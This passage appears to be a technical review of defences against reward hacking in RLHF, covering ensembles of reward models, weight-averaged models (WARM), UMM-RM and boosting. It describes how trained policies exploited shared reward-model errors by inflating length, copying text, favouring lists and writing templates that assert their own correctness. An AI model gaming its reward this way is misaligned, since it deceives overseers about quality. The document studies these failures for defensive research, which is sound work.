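Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better in every row. On TL;DR, separate pretraining roughly doubled the gain from using an ensemble, from 2.0 to 4.7 points at the largest size. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 3-billion-parameter models. This time the judge was PaLM 2, a prompted Google language model that had not seen the preference data. Ensembles of separately pretrained models were still significantly better on TL;DR. On dialogue, the two kinds of ensemble did not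 differ significantly, though both did better than a single model.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and the smallest reward models failed badly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR with KL penalties of different strengths. When they cut the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.01, the T5-XXL score of a policy trained on one small reward model fell from −0.40 to −1.78. The score fell from −0.39 to −1.31 with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with one that varied the pretraining seed. The pretraining-seed ensemble limited the damage, but gaining more reward still made the policy worse.

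With the 3-billion-parameter models, the T5-XXL score kept rising as the penalty weakened. The two kinds of ensemble scored about the same when they used the mean (2.36 and 2.37), but with the median, the separately pretrained ensemble scored 2.43 and the other 2.21. In the same experiments, however, win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Evidently, a judge trained on the ensemble's own preference data can miss hacks that an outside judge detects.

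Later work supports the main finding. Afrin and Shihab (2026) summarise the evidence as showing that ensembles help most when their members already differ before fine-tuning. Their own audit is consistent with this, because in it, pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective ensemble size of little more than one. However, the audit used public models rather than a controlled set of seeds.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

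Some reward hacks persisted even with an ensemble of five reward models that were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning with the 770-million-parameter reward models, and checked whether the training data showed the same tendencies.

| Feature of the answers | In the training data | After training on the pretraining-seed ensemble |
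|---|---|---|
| Dialogue answers in list form | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | About 50% |
| Length of TL;DR summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | About doubled |
| Text copied from the Reddit post | Slight preference for copying | Longest shared sequence about doubled |
| Length and numbers in news summaries | No preference pairs | Both fell rapidly |

Policies trained on individual members moved in the same direction. With three of the five members, the increase in lists was about as large as with the ensemble. The news summaries show why varying the pretraining may make little difference on some tasks. A reward for factual consistency favours short summaries with few specific claims, and the policy could raise its score from every reward model by writing them. On this task, ensembles of either kind improved only slightly on a single model.

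Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the reward hacks that survive ensembling to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Earlier research on classifiers had found that ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between two classes but too little on examples unlike any they have seen. A policy can shift toward outputs on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

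For example, suppose preferred summaries in the training data are slightly longer, and five reward models learn to add between 0.8 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra characters. They add about 0.3 points to a summary 30 characters longer than usual, and between 8 and 12 points to one 1,000 characters longer. The models disagree by several points on the longer summary, but even the lowest of their scores includes at least 8 points for length.

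Training against an ensemble also favours errors that the members share. Suppose one of five reward models overrates flattery by 3 points and the others judge it correctly, while all five overrate lists by 1 point. A policy trained on that model alone gains more from flattery than from lists. A policy trained on the average gains 0.6 points from flattery and 1 point from lists, so it learns to write lists. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' rankings of answers became less alike during reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the policy exploiting shared errors, because the members can diverge on most features while the policy exploits the few on which they agree.

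Three causes can produce these shared errors: the representations that members inherit from a pretrained base, biases in the preference labels, and a lack of labels for the kind of answer the policy learns to write. The table of hacks partly separates these causes. The labels slightly favoured length and copying, and optimisation enlarged those preferences. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels showed no overall preference for them.

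### What members take over from the pretrained base

In the T5 experiments, the base models differed only by seed, so any bias from their shared architecture, training objective or source of web text would belong to c. Comparing base models from different developers can reveal some of this bias.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then checked where two sets of words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists ranked. One set concerned individual achievement ("success", "skills") and the other relationships ("love", "friends").

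Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher, and Gemma-based models the relationship words. For questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models consistently differ in values. The effect was moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words.

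Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models from which the reward models came. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also works in reverse. For any two language models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn π₁ into π₂ is

r(x, y) = λ · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + C(x)

This ratio is erratic for words that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The Gemma and Llama versions that had received only pretraining already ranked the achievement and relationship words differently from each other.

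The differences among the ten public models could still come from their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical preference pairs and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two bases was widest at the start, narrowed during about the first third of training and then persisted. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data made the gap smaller, but it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. Even then, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Gemma and Llama. Two models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also differed strikingly, but that group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

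Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so where they differ, at most one can match the labellers' values. Ensemble members that differ only in fine-tuning seed would all start with the same one of these two preferences. Christian and colleagues kept their random seeds fixed, so they did not measure how far a new seed would shift that preference. But it appeared across separately trained public models on each base model, so a new seed is unlikely to remove it. The main limitation is that the study used one-word answers, which made an exhaustive search possible. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but a chatbot's answers are far longer.

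### Biases in the common labels

If labellers consistently favour a feature that adds no quality, a reward model that fits their choices well will favour it too, whatever its seed or base model. Gleave and Irving describe an example from early summarisation research, in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the first sentences of each article. They attributed this to time pressure on the labellers, who had preferred copied sentences because their accuracy was quick to check.

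Training each ensemble member on different pairs does not prevent shared errors if the same labellers judged all the pairs. The labellers' preference for copying then appears in every member's data. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, training members on separate random samples did not significantly change how well their disagreement predicted error. Varying the data can help with mistakes that happen to fall in only one sample.

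Yue and Vance's 2026 experiment, reported in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared scattered and consistent errors in the training signal. It studied policies trained on a grader's verdicts, so it offers only indirect evidence about reward models trained on labels. The policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were trained to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

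One artificial grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the question and the answer. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of its wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions the grader accepted 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance, so the policy had memorised individual errors without learning anything that carried over.

Errors concentrated on one kind of question, by contrast, made the policy refuse far more questions of that kind. Of the 750 training questions, twelve asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, and the Llama policy already knew all twelve answers. Yue and Vance set the grader's verdicts on these twelve by hand and changed nothing else. When the grader rejected none of the answers, on new questions the policy refused to name 31% of the former capitals it knew. When the grader rejected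 four, the policy refused 85%, and when the grader rejected all twelve, 97%. The changes did not affect the policy's answers about capitals of present-day states.

Combining graders did not help, because they often rejected the same correct answers. Of the correct answers that one language model rejected, 76% to 88% were also rejected by at least two of three models from other developers. A majority vote of five models rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals.

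This contrast may explain why Coste and colleagues found ensembles so effective. Their reversed labels were scattered at random, like the arbitrary code, whereas a labeller's preference for copied text is consistent. Scattered errors can still do harm. When the answer key for one set of questions wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers across all topics, the Llama policy declined to answer 70% of new questions.

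### Missing data where the policy goes

Reward models can share an error even when neither their base model nor their labels are biased. When the training pairs give no evidence about a kind of answer, each model scores it by generalizing from what it learned elsewhere, and similar models may generalize in the same way. The growth in list-form answers is the clearest candidate. Only about one training answer in twelve was a list, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A reward model may have learned to value something that often accompanies lists, such as a clear structure or several suggestions, and seen no examples of lists that were bad for other reasons. These figures don't rule out the possibility that the T5 bases already favoured lists.

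There is stronger evidence that ensemble members disagree outside their training data than there is about where they share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members' rankings diverged, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. Coste and colleagues found that the variance between members nearly tripled when the policy was optimized against their mean score and the labels were clean. Both results show that the policy had reached answers whose scores the training pairs did not determine, but they don't show how large the shared error was on those answers, because that requires a separate measure of the answers' quality.

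More data of the same kind helps only partly. Coste and colleagues found that larger training sets raised the gold score, and that using an ensemble raised it further at every size they tried. Christian and colleagues found that training on more preference pairs weakened the base model's influence. But a larger sample of ordinary answers will still contain few of the extreme answers that a policy produces after long training.

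### Evaluators from several model families

An ensemble of language models from different developers removes two of these causes as far as current practice allows, because its members have different base models and do not share a set of preference labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts used such an ensemble, combining the policy in training, Qwen3-4B, with frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. They asked each model "Is the answer correct?" and used the average of the four log-probabilities of "Yes" as the reward.

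With four evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly than with one, but accuracy still collapsed. The solutions written for a single evaluator had turned into templates that repeated the final answer or asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy trained against four evaluators arrived at similar templates, and most of the evaluators endorsed them. Rentschler and Roberts compare the weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they read.

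The reward averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the four evaluators give "Yes", so it is unlikely that one exploitable evaluator caused the whole collapse. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is −1.23, the same as if all four had given 0.29. The reward is therefore high only when all four give "Yes" a high probability. However, this result comes from small prompted models on one task.

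Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the training problems, and it declined only slightly when they did so for 1%.

### Cheaper ensembles on one base

Training and running several full reward models takes a great deal of memory, which has led researchers to share more of the network between members. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs with three members each. If the language model has M parameters, a scoring layer L and a small add-on called a LoRA adapter A, then k members require:

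| Design | Parameters | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) | The whole network |
| Shared network with several scoring layers | M + kL | The scoring layer |
| Shared network with adapters | M + kL + kA | The scoring layer and the adapter |

A LoRA adapter adds a low-rank correction to the network's weight matrices, so it can change the internal representation with few new parameters. In best-of-n tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, adapters matched separate reward models, and both did better than separate scoring layers. Separate models did not fit in memory during reinforcement learning, where adapters again did better than scoring layers. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, adapters scored 4.35 and scoring layers 4.20, each plus or minus about 0.1. GPT-4 judged the main comparisons.

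However, the adapters performed poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole network on one preference set and then trained the adapters on another. The ensemble members therefore shared both a pretrained base and a first round of preference training. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) in which separate scoring layers performed about as well as a full ensemble, so it is still unclear how the lower-compute designs rank.

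For scoring layers on a frozen network, the limit follows from simple algebra. Let φ(x, y) be the list of numbers that the shared network computes for an answer, and let member j score it as wⱼ · φ(x, y). The average over k members is

(1/k) · Σⱼ wⱼ · φ(x, y) = w̄ · φ(x, y)

where w̄ is the average of the weights. The mean of the ensemble is itself a single scoring layer. It may be a better one than any member, but it cannot distinguish two answers for which the network computes the same φ, and neither can any member. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of this type with ten scoring layers on one Gemma model. It takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 90, and only 20,480 parameters differ between members, or 2,048 for each.

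Zhai and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training loss to encourage diversity among the adapters, and during reinforcement learning they lowered the reward of answers on which the ensemble was uncertain. This kind of term can make the adapters' parameters differ, but it contains no information about which of the members' shared preferences are mistaken.

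## What averaging the weights of reward models removes

A weight-averaged reward model scores an answer in one pass through one network, however many fine-tuned models were averaged to make it. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged reward models", was the first paper to apply weight averaging to reward models.

### From several fine-tunings to one model

The method begins with one pretrained language model, which the developer fine-tunes to imitate good answers, in this case summaries of Reddit posts. Ramé and colleagues saved three versions of the model, after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 fine-tuning steps, and started ten further fine-tuning runs from them on the same preference pairs. The runs differed in the order of the pairs, the learning rate, the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random) and the saved version they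 started from. All ten began with the same scoring layer.

Ramé and colleagues then ranked the ten reward models by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries, written by different language models from those behind the training pairs. They took the best M models and averaged them parameter by parameter:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Here φⱼ is the full list of parameters of model j, and M was 2, 6 or 10.

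Averaging weights helps only if the runs differ. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less training. This helped less, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar to each other.

### Why the models need a common base

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network with useless outputs. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. In network A, the first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives the same scores. But each weight in B is the negative of the weight in the same position in A, so the averages are all zero and the merged network gives every input a score of zero.

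Networks that start from the same pretrained parameters mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning moves them only a short way and corresponding units keep corresponding roles. The property that makes averaging work is called *linear mode connectivity*. Two models have it if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂)

This property means that any weighted average of the two models' parameters gives a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. Earlier research on image classifiers found that the property holds between fine-tuned models with the same pretraining. It fails between networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random parameters.

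Ramé and colleagues tested the inequality on reward models. They merged the weights of pairs that differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint, and the inequality held on the new summaries each time. The gains were small, since the accuracies of the merged and unmerged models all lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

Reward models must share a common base for their weights to be averaged, so separately pretrained models can't be merged this way. However, Afrin and Shihab note that ensembles of separately pretrained models are more robust under optimisation.

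### How close the merged model comes to an ensemble

If the members' parameters lie close together, the merged model's score is nearly the mean of the members' scores. Write φ̄ for the average parameters and φⱼ = φ̄ + δⱼ for those of member j. Expanding each member's score around φ̄ and averaging gives

(1/M) Σⱼ r(φⱼ) ≈ r(φ̄) + (1/2M) Σⱼ δⱼᵀHδⱼ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The first-order terms vanish because the δⱼ sum to zero. What remains depends on the squares of the δⱼ, which are tiny when the δⱼ are small. On the new summaries, Ramé and colleagues found that merged models and ensembles of the same two members had closely matching accuracies.

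To this approximation, a merged model has the same errors as an ensemble whose members share a base. In the notation used for the T5 experiments, with c common to all models, b common to one pretraining and f specific to one run, its error variance is

Var(c) + Var(b) + Var(f)/M

Varying the learning rate and the starting checkpoint may increase f and make it differ more between runs, which gives averaging more to remove. Varying them gives no reason to expect a smaller c or b.

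### Features that only some runs learn

The approximation leaves out the squared terms, and Ramé and colleagues describe what those terms do with a simplified model. In the model, an input consists of several independent features, each of which helps predict the label. A feature has to pass through two layers to affect the score. The first layer extracts it, and the second gives it weight. A run that learns the feature has a 1 for it in both layers, and a run that misses it has a 0 in both.

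Suppose k of M runs learn a feature. Averaging the predictions of all M runs gives the feature a weight of k/M. Averaging their parameters gives it a weight of k/M in each of the two layers, so its weight in the final score is (k/M)². With more layers, the exponent would be higher. The difference between the two final weights, k/M − (k/M)², is the variance across runs in whether they learn the feature, so it is zero when all of them do.

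The following example has six runs and three equally strong features.

| Feature | Runs that learn it | Weight when averaging predictions | Weight when averaging parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Support for its claims | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| A memorised quirk of the training pairs | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Averaging the parameters nearly eliminates the quirk but leaves length at full weight. It also reduces the weight on support for claims, a sign of real quality that two of the runs missed. Length therefore accounts for 68% of the total weight in the merged model, compared with 55% in the ensemble. If some real signs of quality are harder to learn than a shared bias, merging could make the bias relatively stronger.

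That last step goes beyond what Ramé and colleagues claim. They describe the features that every run learns as the ones most likely to generalise, so they expect weight averaging to help. Their argument works when runs learn the same feature because it is useful, but runs can also learn the same feature because they share a base model and a set of labels.

### The experiment with swapped labels

To test whether merging reduces memorisation, Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in a random 25% of the training pairs. They trained two reward models with the same settings on these data, then compared the merged model with the average of the two models' predictions.

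On the swapped pairs, the two models agreed with the wrong label roughly 45% to 49% of the time. They were right about 77% of the time on validation data, so if they had memorised nothing, they would have agreed with the wrong label only about 23% of the time. Both had thus memorised many of the errors. The merged model agreed with the wrong labels less often than the ensemble did. It was also slightly less accurate than the ensemble on correctly labelled training pairs, about equal or slightly better on validation pairs, and better on summaries from other language models.

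Across many pairs of reward models, the merged model's accuracy ranged from about 6 percentage points below the ensemble's to about 2 points above. The largest differences were on the swapped training labels, and the gains on new summaries were about a point or less.

This is a measurement on reward models, and it fits the prediction about features that only some runs learn. But merging would keep any wrong label that both models had memorised in the same way. The swaps were also random, like those of Coste and colleagues, so the test says little about a consistent bias in the labels. (Label noise is a separate concern for boosting, where later components concentrate on pairs that earlier ones got wrong, including mislabelled ones.)

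### Training a policy against the merged model

The larger gains came from reinforcement learning. Ramé and colleagues used very small PaLM reward models to train a somewhat larger PaLM policy to summarise Reddit posts. A much larger PaLM model, prompted to imitate human judgement, labelled the preference pairs and later compared the finished summaries. As a second check, a control reward model, larger than the others and pretrained separately, scored the policy's summaries during training.

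When the policy trained on a single reward model, the control score rose and then collapsed. Merging reward models gave a higher peak and a later fall, and merging six did better than merging two. Merging ten delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four were individually less accurate. The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps on a merge of six models. Its summaries beat the starting policy's in 99.8% of comparisons, and beat those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4%.

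Merging two models also worked better than averaging the predictions of two models, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels swapped. Because of the computation required, Ramé and colleagues did not train a policy on a larger ensemble, so the experiment does not show whether six merged models would beat an ensemble of six.

The merged models also worked with a weaker KL penalty. Because they were harder to exploit, the policy could move further from its starting point before its answers got worse. In best-of-n tests with up to 1,000 summaries per post, the summary chosen by a merged model beat a randomly chosen one in up to 92.5% of comparisons.

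The choice of judge limits what we can learn about shared errors from these figures. If the large PaLM model overvalued length, it would have put this bias into the training labels and then rewarded it in the final comparisons, so a policy that exploited the bias would appear to improve. The control model is a better test for errors inherited from the small models' base, because its pretraining was separate. Its score still fell eventually, even with ten merged models, so merging delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

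### Does a shared bias survive?

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies heavily on summary length, the merged model is likely to do the same. They suggest other methods for such cases, including retraining only the last layer, but do not test them.

A later experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) supports the prediction. A merged model trained on preference data with a consistent bias preferred the biased answer in 96.8% of test pairs, compared with 76.9% for a single reward model. The average score gap in favour of the biased answer was almost the same for both, 0.64 and 0.61, but the merged model's scores varied much less overall, with a standard deviation of 0.97 against 1.68. Merging plausibly removed much of the variation that sometimes outweighed the bias in a single model, and left the bias in place. The experiment used one kind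 of bias and did not compare the merged model with its own members, so it can't establish how much merging strengthens a bias in general.

### One score and no disagreement

A merged model has no separate member scores to compare, so a developer who uses one can't measure disagreement or apply the conservative rules for combining scores. Ramé and colleagues count this as a limitation, though they point out that the plain mean often does about as well as those rules. The loss may matter more when labels are noisy, since Coste and colleagues found the conservative rules most useful then. A developer could keep the original members and run them on a sample of the policy's answers, which would recover some of the information about disagreement with a fraction of the compute needed to run them on every answer.

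### How merging compares with conservative rules

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their own training method with several defences against reward hacking, including WARM. Their method lowers a policy's reward when the signals in its final layer shrink more than they did before training. They trained Llama3-8B policies and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table gives their policy's win percentage minus its loss percentage against each of the other methods, so a lower number means the other method did better.

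| Reward used to train the opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, mean with a penalty for disagreement | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

WARM did better than the single model and the ensemble mean on all four sets. Each conservative rule beat WARM on two sets and lost on the other two. These policies were never compared directly with one another, and two policies can do equally well against a third without being equally good. Still, the results are consistent with Ramé and colleagues' claim that merging can at least match the plain mean, and they suggest that lacking a disagreement signal sometimes hurts performance.

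### UMM-RM: experts within one reward model

*UMM-RM*, first posted in December 2025, describes how to create the variety within one training run. A language model consists of alternating attention layers, which pass information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. The method makes eight copies of a feed-forward layer, called *experts*. One expert processes every word, with a fixed weight of 0.75. For each word, a small router also selects two, four or six of the other seven experts, which share the remaining 0.25. Since different experts process different words, their parameters diverge during training.

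After training on preference pairs, the method merges the eight experts back into one layer:

Θ_merged = 0.75 · Θ₀ + g₁Θ₁ + … + g₇Θ₇, with g₁ + … + g₇ = 0.25

Θ₀ holds the parameters of the expert that is always active. The weights g₁ to g₇ start equal, and the developer then adjusts them on 1,000 preference pairs while everything else stays fixed. The resulting reward model is the same size as the original. In the reported tests, training it took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. It ran as fast as the ordinary model, while the ensemble was about four times slower.

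The merged layer does not compute the average of the experts' outputs, because the layer is nonlinear, and during training most words passed through only some of the experts. *UMM-RM* therefore describes its expected benefits, such as less reliance on one expert's spurious features, as aims rather than guarantees.

In the main test of reward hacking, policies were trained for 3,000 steps on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model scored their answers. With an ordinary reward model built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the gold score rose early and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. With *UMM-RM*, the gold score peaked higher and fell less. The versions trained with four or six routed experts also generally had higher gold scores than four-member ensembles and a WARM model made from three runs.

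Direct comparisons of answers showed smaller differences. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, the policy trained with six routed experts won 36.4% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 21.3%, with the rest tied. Against the policy trained with the mean of an ensemble, the six-expert policy won 22.0% and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert policy won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. These comparisons did not include WARM.

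Some of the ordinary reward models were also very weak, so improving on them is only modest evidence of a better method. The TinyLlama model picked the preferred answer in 44.6% of pairs on a helpfulness test, and one built on a small Qwen model did so in 38.6% of pairs on a harmlessness test, both worse than guessing.

It is also unclear whether merging caused the improvement. In the four-expert version, the merged model gave higher gold scores earlier and held them fairly steadily. In the six-expert version, the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak and then declined, while the score under the unmerged experts generally kept rising. The fixed weight of the always-active expert also affected the results. At 0.1 the policy showed clear reward hacking, and at 0.9 the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tested.

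*UMM-RM* notes that ensembles and WARM remain vulnerable when their members share biases. Its own experts start as identical copies, share attention layers and are trained on the same labels, and the 1,000 pairs used to set the merging weights come from the training data. None of this gives the model new information about a bias common to all the experts. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data, so its scores could not reliably reveal a bias in the labels.

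## How boosting trains a reward model on earlier errors

Boosting changes the training target from one run to the next, whereas averaging scores or model weights combines runs that had the same target. The two main ways to change the target with preference pairs are reweighting and gradient boosting. AdaBoost and RankBoost give misranked pairs more weight in the next run, while gradient boosting trains the next component to predict the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each current score.

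### Reweighting misranked pairs

Freund and Schapire published AdaBoost, a classification method, in 1997. It needs a *weak learner*, which *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* defines as an algorithm whose rules are right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, for some γ > 0. AdaBoost calls the weak learner repeatedly, each time with different weights on the training examples, and adds up the resulting rules.

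Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) adapted boosting to ranking in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* and called the resulting algorithm RankBoost. In one of their test problems, each item paired a search query with a web page, and the algorithm had to rank the correct page above the others returned for that query. A reward model has much the same task when it ranks answers to a prompt.

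Give each preference pair i a weight dᵢ, equal for all pairs at first and always summing to one. For a component h, let

uᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)

be the gap between its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. The gap is positive when the component ranks the pair correctly. Each round then has three steps:

1. Train a component h on the weighted pairs.
2. Choose a weight α for the component.
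3. Multiply every dᵢ by exp(−αuᵢ), then divide by the new total, Z, so that the weights again sum to one.

When α is positive, the third step lowers the weight of correctly ranked pairs and raises the weight of misranked ones. The final score of an answer is H(x, y) = α₁h₁(x, y) + … + α_T h_T(x, y).

If every gap is either +1 or −1, the weighted error ε is the total weight of the misranked pairs, and the best choice of α is the formula in Princeton University's *The training error theorem for boosting*:

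α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

A component with an error of one half gets a weight of zero, and more accurate components get larger weights. Reward models give continuous scores, so their gaps can take more than two values, and a simple numerical search finds the α that makes Z smallest. For scores between 0 and 1, Freund and colleagues give the approximation α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the weighted average gap. A developer can apply the pair weights by multiplying each pair's loss by dᵢ or by drawing training pairs with probability dᵢ.

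Freund and colleagues prove that the share of training pairs that H misranks is at most the product of the Z values from all rounds. Let mᵢ be H's score for the preferred answer in pair i minus its score for the other answer. Multiplying out the updates shows that the average of exp(−mᵢ) over the training pairs equals that product. Since exp(−mᵢ) is at least 1 for any pair that H misranks or ties, the average is at least the share of such pairs.

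When the gaps are ±1, Z equals 2√(ε(1 − ε)). If every component has a weighted error ε of 0.4, the bound on training error is still 90% after five rounds and falls to 13% after 100. So the guarantee is most useful for methods that add hundreds of tiny rules, and few developers would fine-tune a language model that many times.

Rudin and Schapire (2009), in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*, explain why ranking differs from classifying pairs. A function that scores one item at a time always gives a consistent order, whereas a classifier that picks the better of two items may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also prove that when every item is either good or bad, AdaBoost and RankBoost end up ranking the training items equally well, provided AdaBoost can use a constant rule. Preference pairs compare answers only within a prompt, so this equivalence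 does not carry over directly.

RankBoost clearly beat nearest-neighbour and regression methods at recommending films, and Freund and colleagues mention two early applications of it to language processing. These rankers were built from simple rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Ten pairs and three rules

Boosting can find rules that repeated training misses. Suppose, for example, that there are ten preference pairs and three possible rules. The length rule ranks the longer answer higher and misranks pairs 9 and 10. The accuracy rule misranks pairs 1 to 3, and the clarity rule misranks pairs 4 to 7. Each rule scores one answer in a pair 1 and the other 0.

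Consider an idealised seed ensemble in which every member picks the best single rule. Length makes the fewest mistakes, so every member picks length, and the average ranks eight pairs correctly however many members there are. Boosting also starts with length but then changes the weights:

| Round | Weight of each pair: 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–10 | Error of length | Error of accuracy | Error of clarity | Rule chosen | α |
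|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Length | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.25 | Accuracy | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.038 | 0.154 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Clarity | 0.85 |

After the first round, pairs 9 and 10 hold half of the total weight. Accuracy and clarity both rank these pairs correctly, but accuracy's mistakes on the other pairs carry less weight than clarity's, so the second round selects accuracy. The second update raises the weight of pairs 1 to 3, which accuracy ranks incorrectly, so the third round selects clarity.

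The final sum ranks all ten pairs correctly. On pairs 9 and 10, accuracy and clarity together outweigh length, with a gap of 0.73 + 0.85 − 0.69 = 0.89. The smallest gap is 0.57, on pairs 4 to 7.

The precise weights matter little here. No two of the three rules misrank the same pair, so an equal vote would also rank every pair correctly, and with a larger margin. Rudin and Schapire define the margin of a ranking function as its smallest score gap on any training pair, after scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The margin is 0.25 for the boosted sum and 0.33 for the equal vote. Boosting helps by selecting three different rules, whereas picking the best rule afresh each time would have selected length three times.

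Rudin and Schapire also prove that a ranking function with large margins on its training pairs is likely to rank new pairs well. Their proof assumes that the new items come from the same distribution as the training items, which is not true of answers that a policy has been optimised to produce.

The example favours boosting because each component can use only one rule. A fine-tuned language model could learn all three rules at once, and then the first component might leave little for the others to correct. The seed ensemble is also simpler than a real one, whose members would differ at least slightly.

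### What AdaBoost decorrelates

In the table, length has a weighted error of exactly 0.50 in round 2, and accuracy has the same error in round 3. This follows from the choice of α. Before the update, the misranked pairs have total weight ε and the others 1 − ε. The update multiplies these totals by

e^α = √((1 − ε)/ε) and e^−α = √(ε/(1 − ε))

Both products equal √(ε(1 − ε)), so each group holds half of the weight after normalisation. The component just trained therefore does no better than chance on the reweighted pairs. Chan (2021), in *Notes 15*, presents this as the central idea of AdaBoost, because a weak learner that must beat chance on the new weights cannot return the same rule for the next component.

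Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions*, extend the property to continuous scores. The α that minimises Z is the one at which the slope of Z is zero, and this happens exactly when the average gap under the new weights is zero:

Σᵢ dᵢ(new) · uᵢ = 0

After each round, boosting reweights the training examples so that, under the new weights, the latest component is exactly uncorrelated with the labels. *Boosting as Entropy Projection* (Kivinen and Warmuth) shows that, of all the weightings that achieve this, the update gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the previous weighting. This preserves as much as possible of what earlier rounds emphasised.

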